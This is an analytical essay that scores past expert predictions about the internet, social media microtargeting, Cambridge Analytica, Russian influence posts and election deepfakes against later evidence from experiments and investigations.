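| Online networks help groups of zealots to solidify and grow (48%) | 2014 | Capability, use and reach: happened. Effect on people: cannot be checked. Effect on the outcome: partly happened. | Strong for use; weak for both effects |
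| Most people filter out opposing views online, which polarises debate and blocks consensus (32%) | 2014 | Capability: happened. Use: partly happened. Reach: did not happen, since only a minority filtered that heavily. Effect on people: partly happened. Effect on the outcome: cannot be checked, since "meaningful consensus" has no agreed measure. | Moderate |

### A rough Brier score

The experts gave no probabilities, but the share who agreed can stand in for one to illustrate the scoring. Among those who responded to the voting prediction, that share was 32 / (32 + 35 + 15), or 0.39. The prediction failed, so the Brier score is 0.39², or 0.15. That is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% but much worse than the 0.0025 for a forecast of 5%. A 5% forecast would have been sensible at the time, because the Pentagon had cancelled an internet voting trial for Americans overseas in early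 2004 after computer scientists warned that it was insecure.

The score depends on whether the scorer counts the experts who challenged the prediction. Leaving them out raises the share to 32 / 67, or 0.48, and the score to 0.23, which is barely better than the 0.25 a coin toss would get.

For civic involvement the share was exactly half, so the score is 0.25 whatever happened. For extreme communities it was 0.59, which gives 0.17 if the prediction came true and 0.35 if it didn't. For filtering it was 0.39 again, which gives 0.15 if the prediction failed, or 0.37 if the scorer counts the rise in polarisation as enough to make it true. The average over all four ranges from 0.18 to 0.28, so whether the experts did better than a coin toss depends only on the scorer's choices.

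A deeper problem with these scores is that they treat the share of experts who agreed with a prediction as its probability. If every expert had thought online voting was 40% likely to take over, all of them should have disagreed with the prediction, and the share agreeing would have been zero. Raising every estimate to 60% would have moved the share to 100%. A share of 39% could come from a group that was mostly unsure or from one split between enthusiasts and skeptics.

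The sample was also not random. People received the survey because Pew knew of them or a friend forwarded it, so the results describe those 1,286 people and not experts in general. Election officials, who would have had to buy and run the voting systems, might have given very different answers.

### The Arab Spring

A few years later, people became optimistic about the internet again, this time about its effect on dictatorships. They spoke of "liberation technology", a term that the political scientist Larry Diamond helped popularize in 2010. Gibson recounts that in 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, Jared Cohen, who had recently left the US State Department, called Facebook "one of the most organic tools for democracy promotion" ever seen. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had made a more general forecast in 2004, when he told Fox and colleagues that "governments will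 tend toward democracy".

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian writer who had once shared these hopes, argued in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that dictators would learn to use the internet for surveillance, propaganda and distraction. The book came out just as Tunisia's president was losing power, and for a few months Morozov looked badly wrong.

Egyptian activists did use Facebook to call the protest of January 25, 2011, so the predicted use and reach occurred. The internet's effect on the protests is less clear. The government cut off nearly all internet access from January 28 to February 2, and the crowds kept growing. The hope of lasting democracy failed almost everywhere. Egypt's army removed an elected president in 2013, and Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war. Tunisia held free elections for a decade, until its president suspended parliament in 2021. Metcalfe's broader forecast also failed.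 Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights around the world, has found every year since 2006 that more countries declined than improved.

Morozov deserves only partial credit for doubting that the internet would permanently bring down dictatorships. Egypt's army ended the country's democracy by force, and it probably would have done so even if the generals had never learned to monitor Facebook.

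### The 2019 canvassing

When Pew and Elon asked about democracy again in the summer of 2019, the experts were much gloomier. *Many Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* (Anderson and Rainie, 2020) reports the answers of 979 technologists, researchers, business leaders and activists, who were asked how people's use of technology would affect "core aspects of democracy and democratic representation" by 2030. Of these, 49% expected it mostly to weaken them, 33% mostly to strengthen them, and 18% expected little change. Pessimists worried that technology would serve those already in power and that misinformation would destroy trust, and some mentioned deepfakes.

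The two surveys asked different people different questions, and the sample was again not random, so the results don't show that a group of experts changed their minds. The wider mood had also changed after the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election.

The verdict is "not yet due", and one may be hard to reach even in 2030 because the question was vaguer than those of 2004. Nobody specified which aspects of democracy were core or which countries counted. The 2004 predictions had serious flaws, but a scorer can look up a threshold like "more than half of American votes".

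The best measures of democracy are probably the indices from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates countries on elections, courts, free expression and limits on leaders' power. Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit publish similar ratings. A scorer should choose an index before 2030, and should also decide whether to weight countries equally or by population. India is one of 179 countries that V-Dem covers but has more than a sixth of the world's population, so a decline there would barely change an equally weighted average but would greatly lower one weighted by population.

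So far the trend favors the pessimists. V-Dem counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. But these ratings rely heavily on experts' judgment. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have pointed out that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, show much less decline. If experts have become more pessimistic about democracy in general, that may partly explain both their ratings and their forecasts.

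Even a perfect index would show a trend but not its cause. Wars, economic crises and leaders who pack courts can all lower a country's rating, and because nearly every country has the internet, there is no group without it to compare against. Gentzkow had the same difficulty with television for the years after the mid-1950s.

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared regions of 116 countries that got fast mobile internet at different times between 2008 and 2017. People's approval of their government fell when it arrived, but only where the state did not censor the internet. This was partly because people learned about actual corruption. In Europe, populist parties also gained votes. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether these changes weakened democracy or showed that voters were finally finding out what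 their governments were doing.

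## Social media, foreign interference and Cambridge Analytica

By 2019, experts had become pessimistic about the internet, and many people believed that the British company Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to get Donald Trump elected and take Britain out of the European Union. They feared that anyone with enough data about voters could work out what to tell each of them, a fear that predates Facebook by more than forty years.

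### The People Machine

In February 1959 Edward Greenfield, a political consultant, opened the Simulmatics Corporation in New York, hoping to win back the White House for the Democrats. Ithiel de Sola Pool, who later collected the old predictions about the telephone, chaired its research board. According to the historian Jill Lepore in Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, Pool's team gathered election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952. They sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters. One type might be low-income Catholic women in eastern cities who usually voted Democratic. The computer estimated how each type would react to something a candidate might do, then added up the results for each state.

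Greenfield and Pool wrote that if a candidate was considering a strong civil rights speech in the Deep South, the model could predict the "small fraction of a percent difference" it would make in each state. In their example, the speech lost 2 to 3% of the vote in Southern states that the Democrats would carry anyway, but gained half a percent in a crucial Northern one. Their data could hardly have supported such precision, because measuring a share of the vote to within half a point in just one state takes a random sample of about 38,000 people.

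John F. Kennedy's campaign asked the company whether he should play down his Catholic faith or confront the prejudice against it. According to Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018), the simulation suggested that he had already lost most of the votes he would lose in an openly bitter fight over religion. Kennedy confronted the issue that September. But nobody knows how much the simulation influenced him, and an experienced adviser could have reached the same conclusion without a computer.

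When the public learned about the "People Machine" just after Kennedy's narrow win, the reaction was almost entirely hostile, according to the Computer History Museum's *The People Machine*. Critics thought the machine had given Kennedy an unfair and perhaps sinister advantage. His team publicly denied having used Simulmatics, the company behind it, as Lepore recounts in an extract on History News Network. A freelance writer who was also Simulmatics' publicist wrote a *Harper's* article that raised many of the alarming questions, according to Digital Trends. The company had good reason to encourage the alarm, because critics' fears made the machine sound worth hiring. Even so, the company lasted only about ten years.

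### What Cambridge Analytica did

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand name of SCL, a British group of consulting companies. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, was promoting its supposed success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities, according to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024). SCL claimed in its marketing material that it had more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

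The most detailed account of what Cambridge Analytica did comes from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), which enforces data protection law. Its staff reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported the conclusions in a letter to Parliament.

The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had built a personality quiz app. About 300,000 people used it. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, unless those friends had blocked this in their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 for every person who had agreed to use it. Kogan compared the users' quiz results with the pages they had liked, then used the friends' likes to guess the friends' personalities.

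In June 2014 Kogan's company signed a contract to sell this material to SCL. SCL matched it to its existing files on American voters by name, date of birth and location, and eventually had profiles of about 30 million people. Software scored these people for partisanship and other traits and grouped similar ones, so that a campaign could show each group different ads. This method, called microtargeting, resembles Pool's, except that each record described a real person.

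The breach of privacy was serious whether or not it changed any votes. Most of the 87 million people affected had never heard of the app. Copies of the data spread to private Gmail accounts and to other organizations. In April 2017 Nix signed a certificate stating that SCL had deleted all of it, though some of his staff weren't sure the deletion had worked. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and Nix was banned from serving as a company director for seven years.

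Denham found much less evidence for the claims that the company could sway elections. The company had thousands of data points on some people, but far fewer on others. It mostly used standard methods and free software, and its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data it had not used to build the models. Internal messages showed that employees doubted the company's public claims. The investigators suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data in 2016, but couldn't trace specific data to a specific ad.

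This shows that Nix was exaggerating, but not that the ads failed. Standard methods can work well, and the ICO was investigating how the company handled data, so it had no reason to measure whether the ads changed votes.

Denham was firmer about Brexit, concluding that nobody could have used Kogan's data in the referendum because he had supplied SCL with data on American voters only. Cambridge Analytica seems to have done only a little work on the membership list of UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the EU. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* nevertheless states that the company was involved in Vote Leave, the official campaign. The mistake is understandable because Vote Leave did hire AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked closely with SCL.

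Byline Times (2020) objected that newspapers had treated a letter of limited scope as a general acquittal, and that informed critics had never alleged this link. In a UK Parliament transcript, an MP asks Denham about evidence that a former employee, Brittany Kaiser, had published after the letter. The finding on Brexit is well supported, but it is narrower than many of the headlines suggested.

### Do campaign messages change votes?

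A company that slightly improved campaign messages could be dangerous if ordinary messages already changed many votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising with nine of their own. The average effect on candidate choice in general elections was about zero. Their best guess was that campaigns persuaded one in 800 of the voters they contacted in the last two months before the vote. The highest figure consistent with the evidence was about one in 175.

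If a campaign reached every voter and got one in 175 to switch candidates, the margin would shift by just over a percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That could decide a close state, but no campaign reaches everyone, and the best guess for the share of voters who switch is much smaller than one in 175.

Kalla and Broockman think it is hard to persuade voters in general elections because most can rely on party labels and have already heard the arguments that interest them. Their evidence fits this explanation. In ballot measure votes, which have no party labels, campaign contact moved support by about three points on average. Contact several months before a general election often had an effect too, but it faded before people voted.

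There was an exception that matters for microtargeting. Early in the 2016 campaign, the canvassing organization Working America ran experiments to find out which voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting would have, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman. So good targeting can make a difference, at least in door-to-door canvassing. But Working America found these voters by testing its message on people, which takes much more effort than buying a large database.

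The analysis provides little evidence about Facebook in particular, because very few of the experiments tested online ads. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) filled part of that gap by testing anti-Trump ads in five battleground states over eight months. Acronym, a left-leaning group, spent $8.9 million on the ads. They changed overall turnout by −0.06 percentage points (95% interval: −0.30 to 0.17). They seem to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. Neither figure is precise, and the interval for the difference between them runs from almost zero to 1.4 points.

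The ads gained Biden roughly one net vote for every 1,000 people in these groups, if the extra or missing voters in each group would have split about two to one for the candidate the group leaned toward. The ads cost about $4.46 per targeted voter, or more than $4,000 per net vote. The true cost could be much lower, because the experiment couldn't detect people who would have voted anyway but switched from Trump to Biden.

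Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, asked people how they had voted. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, they replaced all political ads in some users' feeds with other ads for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They compared these people with users whose feeds stayed the same, for a total of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. For another group on Facebook, they removed only the ads that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. Allcott and colleagues detected no effect on turnout, knowledge, polarisation, donations, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate.

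Presidential campaigns showed the ads mainly to their own supporters, and 46% of the ads asked for money, while 26% tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. This is the opposite of what people feared from Cambridge Analytica, which was supposed to target undecided voters and exploit their weaknesses.

The results are less conclusive for votes than for attitudes. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, and could rule out effects larger than about 0.027. That equals a change of 2.7 percentage points in the gap between the candidates, which is more than Biden's winning margin in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Arizona or Georgia. (The paper calls the limit 0.027 "percentage points", which must be a mistake.) The data are also consistent with Facebook ads gaining up to 30 net votes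 per $1,000 spent, compared with an earlier estimate of about six for television. The ads could therefore have been cost-effective for the campaigns even though the experiment found no effect on votes.

### Matching the message to the person

Cambridge Analytica's supposed advantage was that it matched ads to personality. The study people usually cite in support is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, published in 2017 by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. In three experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people on Facebook, the researchers used likes to guess who was extraverted or open to new experiences and wrote ads to suit. The matched ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or standard ones. The British Psychological Society reports that in one campaign, for a puzzle game, introverts were 1.3 times as likely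 to click on an ad about winding down after a hard day as on the usual one, which promised "intense action".

These percentages look large because the starting numbers were tiny. The campaign for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 people. A 50% increase would add one purchase for every 16,000 to 24,000 people, depending on whether one in 8,000 is treated as the rate before or after the increase. A gain that small can be valuable to a shop, which can ignore everyone who doesn't buy, but an election result depends on everyone who votes.

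Clicking is also easier than changing one's vote. Few people are strongly loyal to a rival puzzle game, and no one runs ads against downloading this one. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three trials of ads encouraging people from under-registered groups to register to vote, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to abandon a party. The ads reached many people and got fairly high engagement, but had no detectable effect on registrations.

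In 2018, Dean Eckles and colleagues raised another problem with the personality study. Facebook chooses who sees an ad partly by predicting who will respond, so the matched and mismatched ads may have gone to different kinds of people. Some of the difference in clicks may therefore have come from the audience rather than the wording.

Microtargeting can help only if different people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether they do. In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this by first showing political ads to people at random and measuring how much each ad changed opinions in different groups. They then compared three strategies on new participants: giving each person the ad that had worked best for similar people (microtargeting), giving everyone the ad that had worked best overall,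 and choosing ads at random. When all the ads were about the same policy, microtargeting beat the alternatives by an average of 70% or more.

That is good evidence that microtargeting can change opinions more than a uniform message does. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies tested, and targeting by several traits worked no better than targeting by one. A campaign could probably get most of the benefit by using one trait it already has on file, such as age or party, without a secret database of personality profiles.

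Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some to the recipient's demographic and political details. The tailored messages shifted opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also found that customized messages were about as persuasive as a single generic one.

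Some tests of personality matching did find an effect. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated political ads as somewhat more persuasive when the wording suited their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) found that telling people about the targeting didn't remove the effect, which suggests that warning labels may not solve the problem. But people can find an ad persuasive and still vote as they always have, so these ratings are weaker evidence of an effect on votes than the opinion changes in the other studies.

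### Russian accounts in 2016

Fears about targeting soon merged with fears about foreign governments. During the 2016 US campaign, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization with close links to the government, posed as Americans on social media. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people could have seen their posts over two years.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who had answered surveys during the campaign and given researchers access to their Twitter accounts. They extrapolated from this sample to estimate that about 32 million American users could have seen at least one Russian post in the eight months before the election.

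One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to these posts, and a typical user saw none in any given week of the last month. On average, people's feeds contained about four Russian posts a day in that month, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Self-described strong Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Trump anyway, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

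Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how many Russian posts people had in their feeds and changes in their opinions, polarisation or votes. They estimated that exposure had changed support for Trump by −0.18 points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

Hillary Clinton would have needed to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to become president, and lost Wisconsin by 0.77 points. The top of the interval looks dangerously close to that, but only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. Even the highest figure would have moved the overall margin by about

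2 × 0.21 × 0.78 = 0.33 points

which is less than half of what Clinton needed in Wisconsin. If the sample was a fair guide to voters there, Russian posts on Twitter didn't decide the election.

Russia's paid ads were even less likely to have swung the election. Aggarwal and colleagues cite spending of $150,000 on Facebook ads and call it implausible that the ads changed the result through turnout. Allcott and colleagues couldn't rule out a rate as high as 30 net votes per $1,000, at which that money would have yielded 4,500 votes. Trump won the three states by a total of nearly 78,000 votes.

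People's exposure to the posts in the Twitter study was not random, so those who saw more of them may have differed in ways that hid an effect. The researchers knew which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. Their tests on opinions could rule out only fairly large changes, of about 0.2 standard deviations, while a field experiment they cite on targeted issue ads found an effect of about 0.01. They also had no data on unpaid posts on Facebook or Instagram.

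The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of the hacking. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Clinton's campaign chairman, and newspapers and television covered them for weeks. The coverage reached people who had never seen a Russian tweet, so there is no obvious comparison group, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many votes Clinton lost because of it.

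Eady and colleagues suggest that the social media campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Voters who believe that a foreign government chose their president have a reason to distrust the result and perhaps the next one. Warnings that exaggerate foreign influence can do some of the same damage, even if they are meant to protect elections.

### The stronger case for harm

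Social media could have had a large effect even if particular ads and posts had little, because people also use the platforms to get news, argue and organize. To test more of these uses at once, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid some users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote (*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, 2024). Deactivation had little or no effect on polarization or on belief in claims of election fraud. People who left Facebook knew less about general news, but may have believed less misinformation. They may also have become less likely to vote for Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

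Other teams in the same project changed what people saw. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) showed some users posts in chronological order for three months, instead of the order chosen by the platform's algorithm. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change made people measurably less polarised.

These are among the best experiments on social media, but their results apply to a narrow setting. They took place late in a bitter presidential race, when few people were still open to persuasion. Of the 14.6 million Facebook users Meta invited, only about 75,000 completed the first survey. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced unreliable news in ordinary feeds. This may have made the usual algorithm look less harmful than it was at other times.

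The experiments also miss any effect that reaches users and non-users alike. For example, if politicians have become angrier because anger spreads well on Facebook, a person who quits for six weeks still chooses among the same angrier politicians as everyone else.

Two newer experiments found effects on X, formerly Twitter. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them feel about two degrees colder. These effects are small, but ten days is a short time.

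Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved their views on several issues in a conservative direction but didn't change which party they identified with. Switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This may help explain why turning off Facebook's algorithm in 2020 had so little effect, since users had already had years to build up their networks. Finding that removing an algorithm has little effect therefore doesn't show that adding it had none.

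The best evidence on effects across whole regions over several years is still Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya's work on mobile internet, which drew on surveys of more than 800,000 people. Approval of governments fell as mobile internet spread, and it fell more where the state censored traditional media but not the internet. In Europe the governing parties lost votes, but among opposition parties only the populists gained. Something about the medium seems to favor populists in particular, because the other opposition parties should have gained too if voters had simply become better informed about bad governments. But fast mobile internet brings news sites, video and private messaging along with social media, and the study can't separate their effects.

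Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2022) reviewed nearly 500 articles on digital media and democracy from around the world. Many linked digital media to higher political participation and better access to information, especially in autocracies and new democracies. Many also linked it to lower trust, more populism and more polarisation, and these associations were more pronounced in established democracies. Most of the articles reported only correlations, and the link with lower trust may arise because people who already distrust the government seek out different media. The review also counted how many studies pointed each way, so it is hard to judge from it how large the effects are. Even with these limits, the review makes it hard to conclude that social media made no difference to politics.

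### Separate scores for a company and a medium

The claim that Cambridge Analytica could swing elections and the claim that social media would change politics need separate scores because they depend on different evidence. To swing an election, a company has to move enough votes in the right places by a fixed date. Social media could change politics even if no campaign knew how to use it well, for example by making it easier for new parties to find supporters. Doubts about Cambridge Analytica can still look like a defense of social media, because the company came to stand for what people disliked about social media in politics.

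Jack Dorsey's warning falls between the two. When he banned political ads from Twitter as its chief executive in 2019, he wrote that online advertising could "influence votes to affect the lives of millions". In the table, this counts as a claim about large effects, since almost any advertising influences somebody.

| Claim | Horizon | Verdict by link | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer can predict how a speech will change each state's vote to a fraction of a percent (Greenfield and Pool, before the 1960 election) | November 1960 | Capability: did not happen at that precision. Use: happened. Reach, effect on people and effect on the outcome: cannot be checked. | Moderate for capability; strong for use |
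| Cambridge Analytica's profiling can decide a presidential election (implied by Nix's sales pitch, 2016) | November 2016 | Capability: cannot be checked, though the company exaggerated its data and methods. Use: partly happened. Reach and effect on people: cannot be checked. Effect on the outcome: cannot be checked, but experiments on similar ads make it unlikely. | Strong for the exaggeration; weak for the effects |
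| Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to win the Brexit referendum (popular claim, scored as if it were a forecast) | June 2016 | Use: did not happen, so the later links did not happen either. | Strong, though MPs later questioned parts of the ICO's account |
| Russian posts on Twitter decide the 2016 US election (popular claim, scored the same way) | November 2016 | Capability: did not happen. Use: happened. Reach: partly happened, mostly among strong Republicans. Effect on people: no effect found, so a small one cannot be ruled out. Effect on the outcome: did not happen. | Moderate; does not cover Facebook posts or the hacked emails |
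| Online political ads have large effects on votes (Dorsey, 2019, narrow reading) | Not stated; scored to November 2020 | Use and reach: happened. Capability and effect on people: did not happen for turnout; cannot be checked precisely for choice of candidate. Effect on the outcome: cannot be checked. | Strong for turnout; moderate for the rest |
| Social media changes politics by lowering trust in government and helping populists (common warning of the 2010s) | Not stated; scored to 2018 | Capability, use and reach: happened. Effect on people: partly happened, where the state did not censor the internet. Effect on the outcome: partly happened, in Europe. | Moderate; the best study measured mobile internet as a whole |

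## Deepfakes and generative AI, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, two researchers bet on whether a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. About six months earlier, an anonymous user called "DeepFakes" had become notorious for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that it would happen, and Tim Hwang, who directed a program on AI ethics at Harvard and MIT, bet that it wouldn't. To count, the video had to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it, according to a WIRED article quoted by Political Wire. Almost nobody who made a forecast about radio, television or Facebook had agreed with an opponent beforehand on what would prove it wrong. *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018) describes other researchers taking sides too. The stakes were a Manhattan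 for the "yes" camp and a tiki drink for the "no" camp.

No known deepfake met these terms by the deadline. That December, Hwang wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that the technology had not appeared in the US midterms.

The bet is a good model because it named an event, a number and a date, and two people who disagreed accepted the terms. It was also about reach, which is much easier to count than changed votes.

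The bet still had weaknesses. If nobody ever exposed a fake, nobody would know that Crootof had won. The terms also required a view count from the moment of the first debunking, and such counts rarely exist. In June 2025, DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* reported that a fake of Mark Carney announcing transport rules had passed 2 million views. AFP Canada had debunked the video, but the published total doesn't show how many views it had by then. The video also had nothing to do with an election campaign, so it would not clearly have won the bet.

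Because the researchers bet one drink against another, we also can't tell much about the probabilities they had in mind. If both backed the side they thought more likely, Crootof gave the event at least a 50% chance and Hwang at most 50%. Her Brier score is then 0.25 or worse, and his is 0.25 or better. If they had agreed on odds, we could narrow these ranges.

### The warnings about 2020

Hwang also bet that deepfakes would make no significant appearance in the 2020 election. Most of the politicians and technologists whom Meneses quotes were far more worried. Senator Marco Rubio said that a country once needed aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons to threaten the United States, but now needed only a realistic fake video. Brett Williams, a retired major general who had worked at US Cyber Command, called deepfakes "potentially an existential threat". In one survey, 42% of respondents thought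 it very or extremely likely that somebody would use deepfakes to mislead voters in 2020.

Most of these warnings were about what deepfakes "could" do, so they can't be scored. The security firm Nisos disagreed, and its forecast can be scored. About a year before the 2020 election, it wrote that it did "not anticipate widespread deepfake use in disinformation campaigns" in the near term, including that election cycle. Deepfakes were so rare in the campaign that Nisos was right by any reasonable definition of "widespread".

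Meneses calls the firm's view a clear minority opinion. That was probably true among politicians, but less so among specialists. CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* reported before the election that experts agreed a deepfake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt it. Meneses chose quotations to illustrate the alarm, so they can't show how many experts shared it.

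The most discussed fake in the months before the election was a video of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which President Trump tweeted. A more serious case was a 64-page dossier on the supposed Chinese business connections of Biden's son Hunter. Its author, "Martin Aspen", did not exist, and his portrait was AI-generated. Meneses defines deepfakes broadly enough to include such a portrait, so his statement that malicious political deepfakes did not appear is slightly too strong. But the warnings had been about something much worse than a portrait that lent credibility to a written document.

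### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Meneses accepts that the warnings look exaggerated, but argues that the exaggeration was useful because it created a climate in which deepfakes could do little damage. He identifies four factors: social networks intervened, lawmakers passed new laws, the technology was hard to use, and the public had become more aware of disinformation. One way to test the argument is to ask which of these would have kept deepfakes away even without the warnings.

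The warnings about deepfakes probably prompted social networks and lawmakers to act. Facebook and Twitter announced rules against deceptive synthetic media in January and February 2020, and California banned malicious fakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election. But deepfakes were also missing from the 2018 midterms, before any of these rules existed, so whatever kept them away then may also have kept them away in 2020.

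The most likely reason deepfakes did not disrupt politics in 2018 is that they were difficult to use, which would have been true without any warnings. In a 2020 assessment that Meneses quotes, Hwang wrote that an attacker had to avoid being identified, spend time training a model, and find enough recordings of the target. Simpler tricks also worked. In NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020), Hany Farid, a specialist in visual misinformation at the University of California, Berkeley, compared deepfakes to a bazooka and ordinary video editing to a slingshot, and said "it turns out the slingshot works". Meneses concedes that the difficulty was at least partly independent of the campaign against deepfakes. The warnings may have contributed a little, since an attacker had reason to fear that automated filters would notice a deepfake but miss a crude edit.

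Public awareness is harder to classify because much of it came from the 2016 election rather than from warnings about deepfakes. In two survey experiments in autumn 2020, researchers showed 5,724 participants an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, as audio, as text or as a skit by an impersonator. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the deepfakes fooled people no more than the other kinds of fake news did. If that is generally true, a campaign full of deepfakes would have been little worse than one full of ordinary lies, with or without warnings. But the participants had lived through two years of warnings, which may have made them harder to fool.

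Meneses also suggests that social networks blocked some deepfakes before anyone saw them. That is possible if there were only a few, but not if there were many. If a filter catches two-thirds of fakes, slightly more than the winner of Facebook's detection contest did, and each catch is independent, it has about a 13% chance of stopping all of five fakes and about a 1 in 3,300 chance of stopping all of twenty.

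Prevention may therefore have played a part in 2020, but the difficulty of making deepfakes and the success of simpler tricks can explain the result without it. Meneses agrees with another writer that the reason for the absence of malicious deepfakes is "a matter of conjecture". The 2024 elections were a better test, because deepfakes were by then cheap and easy to make.

### What people expected of 2024

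Shortly after the 2020 election, WIRED made a "safe" prediction that warnings about deepfakes would surge again in 2024 and that the technology would be much better by then. Both parts came true. In August 2023, UVA Today reported concern among University of Virginia experts that operatives could swing an election by releasing attack ads containing deepfakes at the last minute. Oren Etzioni made his "tsunami" forecast that December.

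In a large survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Their concern isn't a forecast, because someone can be extremely concerned about an event they think has a 5% chance of happening.

In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation first among global risks for the next two years, which can be read as a prediction with a horizon of January 2026. But a ranking of risks can't be checked without a common scale. The same list put war between states fifth. If the scale is deaths, the ranking was badly wrong, since the war in Ukraine alone killed many tens of thousands of people in those two years. If the scale is damage to public trust, nobody has measured both risks in comparable terms. The category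 also covered every kind of falsehood, with or without AI. The right verdict on the ranking is therefore "cannot be checked", even though journalists quoted it as one of the most authoritative warnings of the year.

### Counting what circulated

Researchers who counted cases in 2023 and 2024 found far fewer than one would have expected from the warnings. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for AI research, identified AI-enabled interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections they considered from January 2023 onward. For the British general election of July 2024, they found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes.

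Many of the cases researchers found were not attempts to fool anyone. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a WIRED collection of AI use in elections around the world. They counted a case as deceptive if it faked a candidate saying something he or she never said, but not if it was parody or a chatbot's mistaken answer to a sincere question. They found that half of the cases were not deceptive. Purdue University researchers who built their own database of political deepfakes found that satire was the most common purpose.

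Company and government statements also suggest that AI played a limited role. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation about elections, politics and social issues on its platforms, according to a review of the US campaign by the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Poynter, 2024). In September 2024 the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center judged that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence operations. A Russian network known as Storm-1516 hired actors for its fake videos, including one in which a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run.

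All of these counts have gaps. The WIRED collection contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so 78 is a minimum and is weak evidence of how common AI content was. Fact-checkers see little of what people send in private messages. Meta's figure doesn't measure reach, and the company had an interest in a low number.

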